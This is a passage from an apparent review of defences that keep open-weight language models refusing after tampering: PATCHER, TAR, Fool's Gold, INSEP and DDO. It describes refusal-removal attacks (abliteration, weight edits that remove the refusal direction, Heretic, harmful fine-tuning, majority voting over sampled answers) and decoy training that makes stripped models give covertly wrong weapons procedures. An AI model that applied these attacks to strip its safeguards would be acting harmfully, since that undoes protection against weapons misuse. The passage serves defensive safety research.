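The main tests use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than TAR's. The attacker trains all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for each source of the attacker's harmful examples. Only the first source matches the data in the simulation.

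| Attacker's data | Ordinary refusal training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (as in the simulation) | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

On familiar data, the improvement is 37.8 points on AdvBench and 20.7 and 32.1 points on two other sets of test requests. The advantage depends heavily on the defender having guessed the attacker's data. With Toxic-DPO, it drops to 4.7 points on AdvBench and roughly 10 to 14 on the other two sets. TAR finishes far behind ordinary refusal training in every row. That counts against it, but TAR was designed for a model five times the size, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

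The ablations partly support the central idea. PATCHER gives little protection with simulated attacks of 50 steps. Lengthening them to 300 steps quickly lowers the attack success rate, but the gains diminish after that. The researchers suggest that longer simulated and real attacks diverge when their data differ, and that more steps cannot make up for this. Replacing the attack vector every 200 defence steps, more often than in the main configuration, lowers the success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8% but requires more computation. Putting all the weight on the attacked model ($\alpha = 1$) can leave the released model incoherent, so the loss on the released weights is necessary even though it does not directly improve durability.

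PATCHER takes 2.25 hours to train, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training and slightly more than 2.25 hours for TAR. After the attacker's fine-tuning, accuracy on mathematics is about the same as without the defence. This helps honest users who want to adapt the model, but it also means that a successful attacker gets a working model. The defence weakens gradually as the attacker's dataset grows. PATCHER and TAR both simulate an attacker who removes refusal by further training, whereas Fool's Gold, a recipe that adds a KL penalty to its refusal loss, simulates a weight edit.

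## Fool's Gold: a refusal loss and a KL penalty around a simulated attack

TAR and PATCHER simulate an attack so that the model's safeguards survive it. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) also simulates an attack, but assumes that it will succeed. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published the recipe in August 2026 and extended it in November. It trains a model to answer many hazardous questions wrongly once an attacker has removed its refusal. The recipe's refusal loss and KL penalty only hold the released model to its original behaviour. *Decoy Direction Optimization*, by contrast, uses a decoy to mislead the attack so that refusal survives.

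The simulated attack is abliteration, a weight edit. Refusal in chat models depends heavily on a signal along one or a few directions in the activations. Abliteration stops the model's layers from writing along those directions and leaves most of the model's knowledge in place.

Russinovich tests the idea on requests about chemical and biological weapons, where acting on an answer takes time and money. If many answers contain an error that ruins the procedure, and nothing marks which ones, an attacker has to check every step. Someone who can do that needs the model less. The argument fails if the attacker has another source of correct answers or can remove refusal from a public copy of the original model. The eight models in the tests were all public already and stand in for new releases.

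### Three losses in two states of the model

To prepare the training data, Russinovich takes hazardous prompts from public safety tests and keeps those that the original model refuses every time. For Qwen3-14B, this left 437 of 601 prompts. Russinovich then strips refusal from the original model, collects its answers, and discards those that an AI judge rates as too weak to be dangerous. The stripped model rewrites each remaining answer as a decoy, with the same tone, length and confidence but one critical element wrong. Because the model writes its own decoys, the training targets stay close to text it would produce anyway. For Qwen3-14B, 226 decoys passed the automatic checks.

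The first training stage minimises

$$L_{\text{seed}}(\theta) = L_{\text{decoy}}(\theta) + L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) + 2\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta)$$

with

$$L_{\text{decoy}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\mathcal{A}(\theta)}(d \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(\rho \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

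Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release, $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ for the same weights after a simulated attack, and $\theta_0$ for the original model. The decoy is $d$, and $\rho$ is the refusal the original model wrote for the prompt.

| Term | State of the model | Prompts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy loss | After the simulated attack | Hazardous | The flawed answer |
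| Refusal loss | As released | Hazardous | The original model's own refusal |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | As released | Harmless instructions and worked mathematics | The original model's full output distribution |

The decoy loss and the refusal loss favor opposite responses to the same kind of prompt, but training can satisfy both because they apply to different states of the same weights.

Simulating a weight edit takes much less compute than TAR's simulated fine-tuning and needs less approximation. The edit is a single linear operation, so the trainer can apply it in the forward pass and differentiate through it. The simulation is still approximate because the trainer re-estimates the refusal direction only every 100 steps. This stage takes 300 steps and trains LoRA matrices, which the developer merges into the weights before release.

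The KL penalty puts the changed model first, the reverse of the order in the generic formula given earlier. This order suits the purpose because it heavily penalizes anything new that leaks into the released model. Suppose the changed model gives a 1% probability to an opening that the original would use once in a billion replies. The divergence is about 0.15 nats with the changed model first, but only about 0.01 with the original first.

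The penalty protects only the behaviour that its prompts exercise. It used 392 prompts for Qwen3-14B, 100 of them mathematical. When Russinovich left out the mathematical prompts, the model lost 4 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, even with the penalty on. With those prompts included, scores stayed within about 2 points of the original.

### Preference training on the model's own answers

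The first stage soon reaches a limit. The loss on the decoys drops to about 0.02 nats, so the attacked model can reproduce them almost perfectly, but it still gives many usable answers when it generates its own text. It retains the underlying knowledge and uses it to compose new, correct text.

A second stage therefore trains on the attacked model's own answers. In each round, the developer attacks the current checkpoint and samples 16 answers to each training prompt. A judge then marks an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. As in TAR's refusal version, the trainer applies direct preference optimisation to the model under simulated attack, but here the preferred answer is a flawed one and the rejected answer is a usable one. The refusal loss and KL penalty still apply to the released state throughout, and both remained almost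 flat, at no more than 0.01 and 0.002 respectively.

On Qwen3-14B, 38.9% of answers to unseen prompts were flawed after the first stage. Over four rounds of preference training, that share rose to 56.4%, 76.4%, 87.2% and 89.9%. By the fourth round, only 1.9% of the sampled training answers were still usable, leaving little to train on. The first stage is still necessary. In a test on an older model, Gemma-3-27B, preference training without it produced 5% flawed answers, barely more than the undefended model's 3%. The first stage alone produced 39%, and one round of preference training raised that to 69%.

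Further rounds run only while the flawed share is rising and enough usable answers remain. They also stop if the model refuses too many harmless requests.

### The marker experiments

A controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B separates the effect of the simulated attack from that of the refusal loss and KL penalty, which were the same in all runs. Russinovich trained the model to answer certain prompts with a fixed, harmless marker instead of a decoy. Some runs computed the marker loss on the model under simulated attack, as the full recipe does with decoys, and the others computed it on the unmodified model. Each kind of training used three random seeds, and each seed was tested on 101 unseen prompts before and after a freshly derived attack.

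| Marker training | Marker before attack | Marker after attack |
|---|---|---|
| With simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Without simulated attack | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The percentages are average probabilities that a reply opens with the marker. Nearly all of the 0.55% comes from one seed, which gave 1.64%, while the other two gave less than 0.004%.

Because the constraints were identical, the difference in behaviour after the attack comes from the simulated attack. The refusal loss and the KL penalty created no protection that carried over into the attacked model, and they do not fully protect the released one either. Without the simulated attack, the marker loss acted on the same state as these constraints and mostly overrode them (78.31%). They preserve the released behaviour well when the new behaviour can appear in a different state.

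An earlier ablation used the same kind of marker and varied the constraints. The rank in the table is the median position of the marker's first token when all possible next tokens are ordered by probability. In the original model, this rank is about 46,000.

| Simulated attack | Constraints | Marker on 64 harmful training prompts, before attack | Rank on those prompts | Probability on unseen harmful prompts |
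|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 64 | 1 | about 1 |
| No | None | 64 | 1 | about 1 |
| Yes | Refusal loss | 0 | 217 | 0.00000000008 |
| Yes | KL penalty | 0 | 8 | 0.00008 |
| Yes | Both | 0 | 360.5 | 0.00000000002 |

Without constraints, the marker dominated the released model's replies and the model stopped refusing, whether or not training included the simulated attack. Either constraint alone kept the marker out of replies to harmful prompts and preserved refusal. The marker's probability under simulated attack was close to 1 in every row, so the constraints did not weaken the behaviour there.

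The refusal loss made the marker very improbable on harmful prompts but had little effect on harmless ones, where the model still produced it on 41 of 64. The KL penalty suppressed the marker on both kinds of prompt, but on harmful ones it left the marker a million times more probable than the refusal loss did. With both constraints, the model produced the marker on none of the harmless prompts. Adding the KL penalty to the refusal loss therefore matters mainly for ordinary use, since on harmful prompts it lowered an already negligible probability by a further factor of five.

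The penalty preserved refusal even though it was measured only on harmless prompts, where a loss of refusal does not increase it. This is probably because the marker spread well beyond the harmful prompts, as the 41 harmless cases suggest, so the penalty suppressed it everywhere. The penalty might not have prevented a change confined to harmful prompts.

The second row of this table is a poor control for the simulated attack because it also omits both constraints, a problem the later three-seed experiment fixes. Both experiments used one model and a harmless string, so applying their results to the decoy recipe requires an inference. That seems fair for the general roles of the simulated attack and the constraints, but less so for the exact sizes of their effects.

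### Results on eight models

Russinovich applied the full recipe to eight models from five families and attacked each defended checkpoint afresh, and every checkpoint eventually lost its refusal. The tests counted flawed answers only after there was evidence that the attack had worked, meaning that the model no longer refused and gave coherent, compliant answers. Otherwise a failed attack could be mistaken for a good defence. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, an attack that had worked on one checkpoint failed completely on the next, but a newly derived one succeeded.

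The judge, GPT-4.1, breaks each answer into its critical elements and checks them one at a time. When the same judge gave each answer a single overall score, decoys and correct answers scored nearly the same (8.36 and 8.30 out of 10). An ordinary attack success rate would not separate them either. It would count nearly all of these attacks as successful, so the figures below cannot be compared with those for TAR or PATCHER.

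To pass, a model had to give fatally flawed answers at least 40% of the time after an attack. Before an attack, it had to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests, refuse harmless requests at most 10 percentage points more often than the original model, and lose no more than 2 points in mathematics.

| Model | Flawed after attack, original | Flawed after attack, defended | Gain (points) | Harmless requests denied, change (points) | GSM8K, original → defended |
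|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed) | 13.6% | 20.2% | 6.6 | +6.6 | 90% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 37.8 | +9.2 | 88% → 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | 58.5 | +8.5 | 97.2% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 71.3 | +3.1 | 93% → 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | 27.4 | +0.6 | 94.2% → 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 83.9 | +1.6 | 98% → 98% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% | 55.3 | +1.5 | 93.6% → 93.0% |

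The eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, was released after Russinovich had frozen the recipe and the test set, and it also passed. Across the seven models that passed, 51% to 90% of answers were fatally flawed.

These figures come from prompts that were also used to choose which checkpoint to report, which could inflate the results. On separate test prompts, the rates for five models stayed within 5 points of these figures. Two other models were tested on prompts that had not been used at any earlier stage. On those, gemma-4-31B still gained 75.5 points, but the gain for gpt-oss-20b fell by half, to 13.5. Without any defence, gpt-oss-20b already gave flawed answers nearly half the time, so the recipe could add less.

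The behaviour is hard to edit out. On Qwen3-14B, researchers used the judge's own labels to look for a second direction whose removal would restore correct answers. The best attempt still left 57% of answers flawed and made them worse in other ways.

### What the constraints cost, and the helpfulness pin

The refusal rate before an attack stayed at 99.7% or higher on every model except GLM-4.5-Air, where it fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. General knowledge scores barely changed. The main drawback is that the models refuse more harmless requests. The estimated increase is 8.5 points for both Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 11, so either model could exceed the 10-point limit.

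The rise in denials of harmless requests limits how strong the defence can be. A second preference round on Qwen3.5-27B would have raised the flawed share from 50.8% to 73.4%, but the checkpoint was ineligible because these denials rose by 16.4 points. The same limit ruled out a fourth round on the 122-billion-parameter model.

Russinovich adds a third constraint, the "helpfulness pin", to reduce the problem. The refusal loss covers hazardous prompts and the original KL penalty covers ordinary ones, but neither covers harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The pin uses 200 such requests, applying a cross-entropy loss to helpful answers and extending the KL penalty to the same prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the hardest case, it cut the increase in denials after one preference round from 20.3 to 14.6 points. That was still over the limit, so Russinovich reports this model's checkpoint from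 before preference training, which gives too few flawed answers to pass.

Denial rates don't measure every kind of damage. On harmless questions about laboratory protocols, the released gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value 5.3 points more often than the original model. Some of the decoy behaviour had apparently spread to harmless questions despite both constraints. The marker runs are consistent with this. Divergence from the original model was about 0.002 on the harmless prompts used in training and 0.02 to 0.05 at the start of replies to unseen harmless prompts. The two measurements are not quite comparable because the second covers only the start of each reply, but a penalty evidently keeps a model closer to the original on the prompts used in training.

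The defended model keeps the original model's weaknesses along with the rest of its behaviour. Someone who gets past refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, without changing the weights, receives answers of the original quality. On Qwen3-14B, 18.6% of such answers were fatally flawed, about the same as the 20.0% from the original model.

### Later fine-tuning

The recipe simulates a weight edit, but an attacker with the weights can also train the model. Russinovich tried reinforcement learning on the defended Qwen3-14B, with a reward for complying with harmful requests. This removed nearly all refusal, but the flawed share was 62.5% with LoRA training and 53.0% when all the weights were trained, compared with 8.1% for the same kind of attack on the original model. So the behaviour carries over to an attack the defence never simulated. A reward for compliance cannot favour correct answers over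 decoys, because both comply. Adding a reward for answers that agreed with one another lowered the flawed share to 32.1%.

Supervised fine-tuning after a weight edit weakened the defence further. The first test used correct, harmless laboratory protocols, which an attacker can easily find and trust.

| Fine-tuning after the edit | Flawed, defended Qwen3-14B | Flawed, original Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
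| None | 83.4% | 20.4% |
| 300 steps, 2,000 examples | 60.3% | 43.8% |
| 3,000 steps, 20,000 examples | 42.4% | 34.0% |

The gap between the two models shrank from 63 points to about 8, but the defended model's answers didn't become more accurate. It stated 16.3% of critical elements correctly before the fine-tuning and 16.0% after the longer run, compared with 51.6% for the attacked original. Fine-tuning turned definite errors into omissions and vague wording, which don't count as fatal flaws. The gap also narrowed partly because the original model got worse.

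The flawed share was still falling at the largest budget, and nobody knows where it would settle. Russinovich also tested only one order, with the edit before the training.

Harmful data worked better for the attacker. After fine-tuning on another model's harmful answers, which no one had checked for accuracy, Qwen3-14B's share of flawed answers fell to 29.5%, not far above the 20.4% for the attacked original. An attacker with such data already has access to a model that answers harmful requests, though possibly a less capable one. The claim does not cover fine-tuning on answers known to be correct, on the reasoning that an attacker who has them already has what the defence is meant to withhold.

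These tests cover one model, but they are enough to rule out any general claim that the recipe resists fine-tuning.

### Repeated sampling and detection

An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers. Errors that vary between answers tend to cancel out, so correct values that recur stand out. With 64 answers per prompt, this method recovered a fully correct procedure on 8.3% of the tested prompts for the defended Qwen3-14B, against 96% for the attacked original. The figures were 25% and 62% for gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3.5-27B they were 62.5% and 75%, so the defence on that model makes little difference to an attacker who asks repeatedly.

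Each of these figures comes from only 24 prompts. In a larger run on Qwen3-14B, with 74 prompts, recovery was 15% against 81%. The attacker's method treated 15 of that run's combined answers as reliable, but ten of the 15 contained a critical error. The preference rounds had made some of the model's errors consistent enough to win the vote.

Russinovich also gave the attacker a perfect checker, which could confirm a correct value but not supply one. Recovery on Qwen3-14B then reached 41.7%. The remaining prompts failed because the model never produced the right value for some elements, even in 64 attempts.

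A simple classifier trained on a small number of labelled examples can pick out many of the wrong answers from the model's activations, which also qualifies the claim that nothing marks them. When it kept only the most promising eighth of the answers from Qwen3-14B, the share of flawed answers dropped from 87.4% to 19.7%. Someone has to supply correct labels first, and many of the answers that pass the filter are vague, with only 37.6% usable. Still, the headline rates overstate the protection against an attacker with some expertise.

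### The human audit

An AI judge determined all the shares of flawed answers given so far. To check it, an expert in chemical and biological weapons reviewed 140 answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. The expert could not reach a verdict on 39. Among the rest, the judge had called 49 answers fatally flawed, and the expert agreed on 85.7% of them. But the expert also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers the judge had passed.

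A stricter standard raises the flawed share for the defended and the undefended model alike, and it raises the lower one more. If $F$ is the judge's flawed share, the adjusted share is

$$F' = (1 - 0.143)\,F + 0.404\,(1 - F)$$

For the attacked Qwen3-14B, this moves the defended model from 89.9% to 81.1% and the original from 18.6% to 48.8%, so the gain shrinks from 71.3 points to 32.3. Every gain shrinks by the same factor, to about 45% of its former size. The adjusted gains for the six passing models in the audit range from 12.4 points for gpt-oss-20b to 38.0 for gemma-4-31B. The audit doesn't include Qwen3.8-27B, which was added to the study too late.

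The adjustment assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both kinds of model, but the audit suggests that it doesn't. Of the flawed answers the expert found, the judge missed 17 of 22 from undefended models but only 6 of 39 from defended ones. The true gain could therefore be smaller than half. The size of the correction is very uncertain because the audit had only one expert and about a hundred usable verdicts. It is safer to conclude only that the defence makes stripped models less reliable, without quoting a figure for how much.

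### The danger to innocent users

People also download stripped models for harmless reasons. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable and describes the result as "a stifling intellectual climate". A user who shares that view and downloads one of the thousands of stripped models that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face could not tell from its answers that the original developer had trained the model to mislead.

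The errors also extend to subjects other than weapons. On other kinds of harmful request, which no decoy had covered, the defended Qwen3-14B, once attacked, gave fatally flawed answers 84% of the time, compared with 21% for the attacked original. On harmless laboratory questions, the defended gpt-oss-20b, once attacked, gave the correct value 9.8 percentage points less often than its undefended counterpart.

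A flawed procedure can be more dangerous to the person who follows it than a correct one. An AI screen of 1,408 training decoys rated 58% as inert or safer than the true procedure and 8.8% as plausibly more hazardous. The more hazardous group included 6.9% of the answers that defended models wrote after being attacked, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers that undefended models produced by accident. Russinovich has since added a screen that removes more hazardous answers during preference training, beginning with Qwen3.5-122B, but says that safe deployment would need stronger supervision of the decoys than the study provides.

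Russinovich therefore requires developers who use the method to state in the model's documentation that versions with altered weights may give false answers, and to attach a signal that identifies where the model came from. The warning should do little to weaken the defence, since knowing about the decoys does not reveal which answers are wrong. But it may not reach the people at risk, because those who remove a model's refusals and re-upload it write their own documentation.

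## INSEP: reducing the refusal signal that weight edits rely on

Fool's Gold lets a weight edit remove refusal but spoils the answers that follow. INSEP, published by researchers at J.P. Morgan in November 2026, aims to prevent the edit from removing refusal. It trains the model until the usual method of locating refusal in the activations finds very little signal, while other loss terms keep the model's refusals and ordinary answers as they were. In its developers' tests, INSEP resisted weight edits better than six other defences, but it made almost no difference when the attacker fine-tuned the model instead.

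### The refusal direction

A layer's activations for one prompt form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful prompts tend to land in a different region from harmless ones. The refusal direction runs from the average harmless point to the average harmful point. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing this one direction from a chat model's activations largely disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. An attacker can make the removal permanent by editing the weights, and needs only examples of harmful and harmless prompts to do so.

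The same direction matters for jailbreaks, which don't change the weights. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) studied successful prompts from four jailbreak methods. The prompts had pushed the activations along the refusal direction towards the harmless side. When the researchers reset the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

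Still, one direction accounts for only part of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. A defender might therefore be able to shift refusal onto parts of the model that the standard edit does not change.

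### The separability ratio

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how clearly the refusal direction stands out. Let $p(x)$ be the position of prompt $x$ along the estimated direction, $U$ a set of harmful prompts and $S$ a set of harmless ones. The separability at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell(\theta) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

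Suppose the two averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1. The ratio is 4²/(1 + 1) = 8, and the groups barely overlap. If the averages were only 1 apart, the ratio would be 1²/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the groups would overlap heavily. Halving every activation in the first case would reduce the gap to 2 and each variance to 0.25, so the ratio would still be 8. Shrinking all the activations equally therefore doesn't lower the loss. Training has to bring the averages together or spread each group out, and in practice it does both. At one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 150 training steps reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation within each group from 0.39 to 1.33.

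At every step, the trainer re-estimates the direction as an attacker would on the finished model. By default, the loss acts on the layer with the highest ratio at that step.

Each step also concentrates on the prompts that are easiest to tell apart, keeping 64 of 128 harmful prompts and 64 of 128 harmless ones. The trainer has to fix an axis before choosing them, because there are more dimensions than prompts and some direction will separate any sample perfectly. It uses the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average relative to their spread. There are about $10^{37}$ ways to pick 64 prompts from 128, but the best choice is always a run of consecutive prompts along the axis, which leaves 65 possible runs in each group and 4,225 pairs to check.

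### Three losses that preserve behaviour

Lowering separability alone could erase refusal itself. A model can easily lower separability by processing harmful and harmless prompts the same way, but it then has to refuse both or answer both. Linear concept erasure, an older family of techniques, changes activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. Applying it to refusal would remove the behaviour along with the signal.

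INSEP therefore trains a LoRA correction on four terms:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda_d \frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r R(\theta) + \lambda_c C(\theta) + \lambda_p P(\theta)$$

Here $d(\theta_0)$ is the separability before training, and the default weights are 4, 4, 2 and 2. $R$ is the cross-entropy loss on the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and $C$ is the same loss on its answers to harmless ones. $P$ trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", which the trainer draws from a pool of 86 and changes at every step. This addresses the dependence on the first few words that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary refusal training. The training data leaves out harmful prompts that the original model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so the model isn't trained to repeat those mistakes.

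The published settings list a KL penalty with a weight of zero, so INSEP uses only written refusals and answers to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

Brugere and colleagues trained seven defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. Four of the five attacks are weight edits, including the basic removal of one direction, the removal of several local directions, and Heretic, which searches for its own settings. The fifth attack instead forces the model to begin its response compliantly.

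A classifier scores the harm in each attacked model's answers from 0 to 1. Because a broken model also scores low on harm, the researchers measured coherence, over-refusal, accuracy on MMLU, and directness, the share of replies that address the question instead of dodging it. They combined these in one score:

$$\text{Composite} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \tfrac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{original MMLU}}\right)$$

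In the table, the first three figures are averages over the models. Coherence and over-refusal are each defence's worst result on any model.

| Defence | Harm, average attack | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Lowest coherence | Highest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 95% | 22% |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 62% | 25% |
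| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 97% | 17% |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 66% | 87% |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 10% | 30% |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 99% | 10% |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 98% | 7% |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 19% | 46% |

ReFAT and ART train models to keep refusing under a simulated edit. LAT trains them against disturbances to their activations, AMRA disguises the refusal signal, and Booster defends against fine-tuning.

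INSEP has the highest composite score on all eight models under the average attack, and on seven under the worst attack. The exception is Mistral-7B, where harm ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 depending on the attack. Ranking by harm alone would sometimes put a broken model first. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, LAT had a harm score of about 0.003 under every attack, but it refused 87% of harmless requests.

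INSEP also has drawbacks, which were clearest on the three largest models. Over-refusal roughly doubled on each of them, reaching 22% on Phi-4, and MMLU accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

The comparison probably overstates INSEP's advantage somewhat. Its developers had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the published descriptions, and they ran ART alone although its creators proposed it as an addition to other defences. They tried 100 configurations of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. With tuning, the best rival, Representation Rerouting, rose from 0.459 to 0.763, compared with 0.864 for INSEP at its default settings. INSEP still leads on that model, but by much less than the default results imply.

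### What each loss adds

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B removes parts of the objective. The harm figures are averages over the five attacks, calculated from the study's results for each.

| Variant | Harm | Coherence | Over-refusal | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.50 | 99% | 5% | 0.471 |
| Full INSEP | 0.06 | 100% | 7% | 0.878 |
| Random choice of prompts and layer | 0.07 | 99% | 7% | 0.856 |
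| No refusal loss | 0.12 | 99% | 6% | 0.798 |
| No loss on compliant openings | 0.16 | 100% | 6% | 0.774 |
| No separability loss | 0.25 | 100% | 5% | 0.705 |
| No separability loss, random choice | 0.26 | 100% | 5% | 0.692 |
| No loss on harmless answers | 0.03 | 59% | 29% | 0.486 |

More than half of the improvement came from training on the three behavioural losses alone, which raised the composite from 0.47 to 0.69 without using separability. But with these losses alone, harm stayed between 0.38 and 0.45 under three of the four weight edits. The full objective brought it below 0.08 under all three. The elaborate selection of prompts and layers added little.

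The loss on compliant openings unexpectedly protects more against the basic weight edit than against the attack that forces such an opening. Removing it raised harm from 0.05 to 0.27 under the weight edit, but from 0.02 to 0.06 under the forced opening. Perhaps a model that can refuse after it has begun to comply depends less on a single decision at the end of the prompt, though no experiment tests this.

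Without the loss on harmless answers, the model gets the best harm score but becomes much less usable. Results also varied widely between the three seeds. No variant removes all the behavioural losses at once, so the experiments do not directly test whether lowering separability alone would erase refusal. They do confirm that ordinary answers need protection, and in INSEP a plain cross-entropy loss is enough without a KL penalty.

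### What an attacker can still find

INSEP hides the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction but leaves it intact elsewhere. The researchers measured the chance that a random harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a random harmless one, where 0.5 means no separation. On Llama-3.2-1B, training lowered this chance from 0.997 to 0.488 for the refusal direction. It stayed at 0.999 for another direction, chosen to account for how widely the activations vary in each dimension.

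A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 in each dimension, and the variance within each group is 1 in the first dimension and 0.0001 in the second. The line between the averages runs diagonally, so the variance along it includes the first dimension's large variance, and the separability is only 0.02. Along the second dimension alone, the separability is 50.

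However, a direction can separate the prompts perfectly without controlling refusal. Editing out this alternative direction produced a harm score of 0.036 on the defended model, about the same as the 0.032 from the usual edit. On the undefended model, the alternative edit scored 0.40 and the usual edit 0.54. The alternative direction already separates the prompts at the first layer, which suggests it reflects their content rather than the decision to refuse.

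Most of the attacks estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data. In a test with unfamiliar prompts, harm was still 0.033, compared with 0.489 without the defence. INSEP did less well when the attacker could also choose where in the prompt to read the activations, with worst-case harm of 0.33. Training on the last five positions reduced that to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, and they present INSEP as making attacks harder.

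### Simulated edits and decoys

Other defences leave the refusal direction visible and train the model to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues designed ReFAT mainly against jailbreaks. It repeatedly estimates the direction from fresh samples of prompts, removes it while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead removes a direction computed before training. The paper reports that when the direction was updated during training, it became unstable and often stopped controlling refusal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces ART, which builds a simulated weight edit into the loss. The paper reports that ART lowers the success of edits and forced openings by 10% to 20%.

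Brugere and colleagues object that an attacker can estimate a slightly different direction from the one used in training. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO) reports results for ReFAT that fit this objection. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ReFAT, standard removal of the direction succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% without a defence, but Heretic, which searches more widely, succeeded on 85.3%. The 4.4% result is also far better for ReFAT than its result in the INSEP benchmark, which is another reason not to read too much into that benchmark's ranking.

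DDO leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a larger decoy signal. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts trigger strong activity at right angles to the refusal direction. If the refusal part of the difference between the averages has length 1 and the decoy part has length 10, the attacker's estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with refusal, so the edit targets almost only the decoy.

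The DDO loss includes a refusal loss and a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original on harmless prompts. Another term simulates the edit and penalises any change it causes in the output, and the last favours a refusing first word over a compliant one. The ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct bears directly on the KL penalty:

| DDO variant | Attack success after standard removal | Harmless look-alike requests answered |
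|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Full DDO | 1.8% | 91.6% |
| No KL penalty | 22.4% | 86.4% |
| No first-word term | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| No simulated edit | 43.2% | 82.0% |

In INSEP, a KL penalty measured only on harmless prompts appears to help refusal survive an edit, as well as preserving ordinary behaviour. The paper attributes this to the penalty stabilising the optimisation. This result comes from one model, and the simulated edit and the first-word term both matter more than the penalty.

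One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU. The protection weakens against a persistent attacker. Heretic succeeds on 18% of requests, and repeated re-estimation succeeds on up to 65%. In the same repeated test, the attack's success rate reached 58% against the best of the trained defences. The INSEP benchmark predates DDO, so no direct comparison of the two exists.

### Fine-tuning is a separate problem

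A defence against either fine-tuning or weight edits often gives little protection against the other. Kuo and colleagues applied weight edits to models with two defences against fine-tuning attacks: the refusal version of TAR, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edits raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR, compared with 13% to 85% for ordinary refusal training. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With one version chosen in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and only 6% for TAR.

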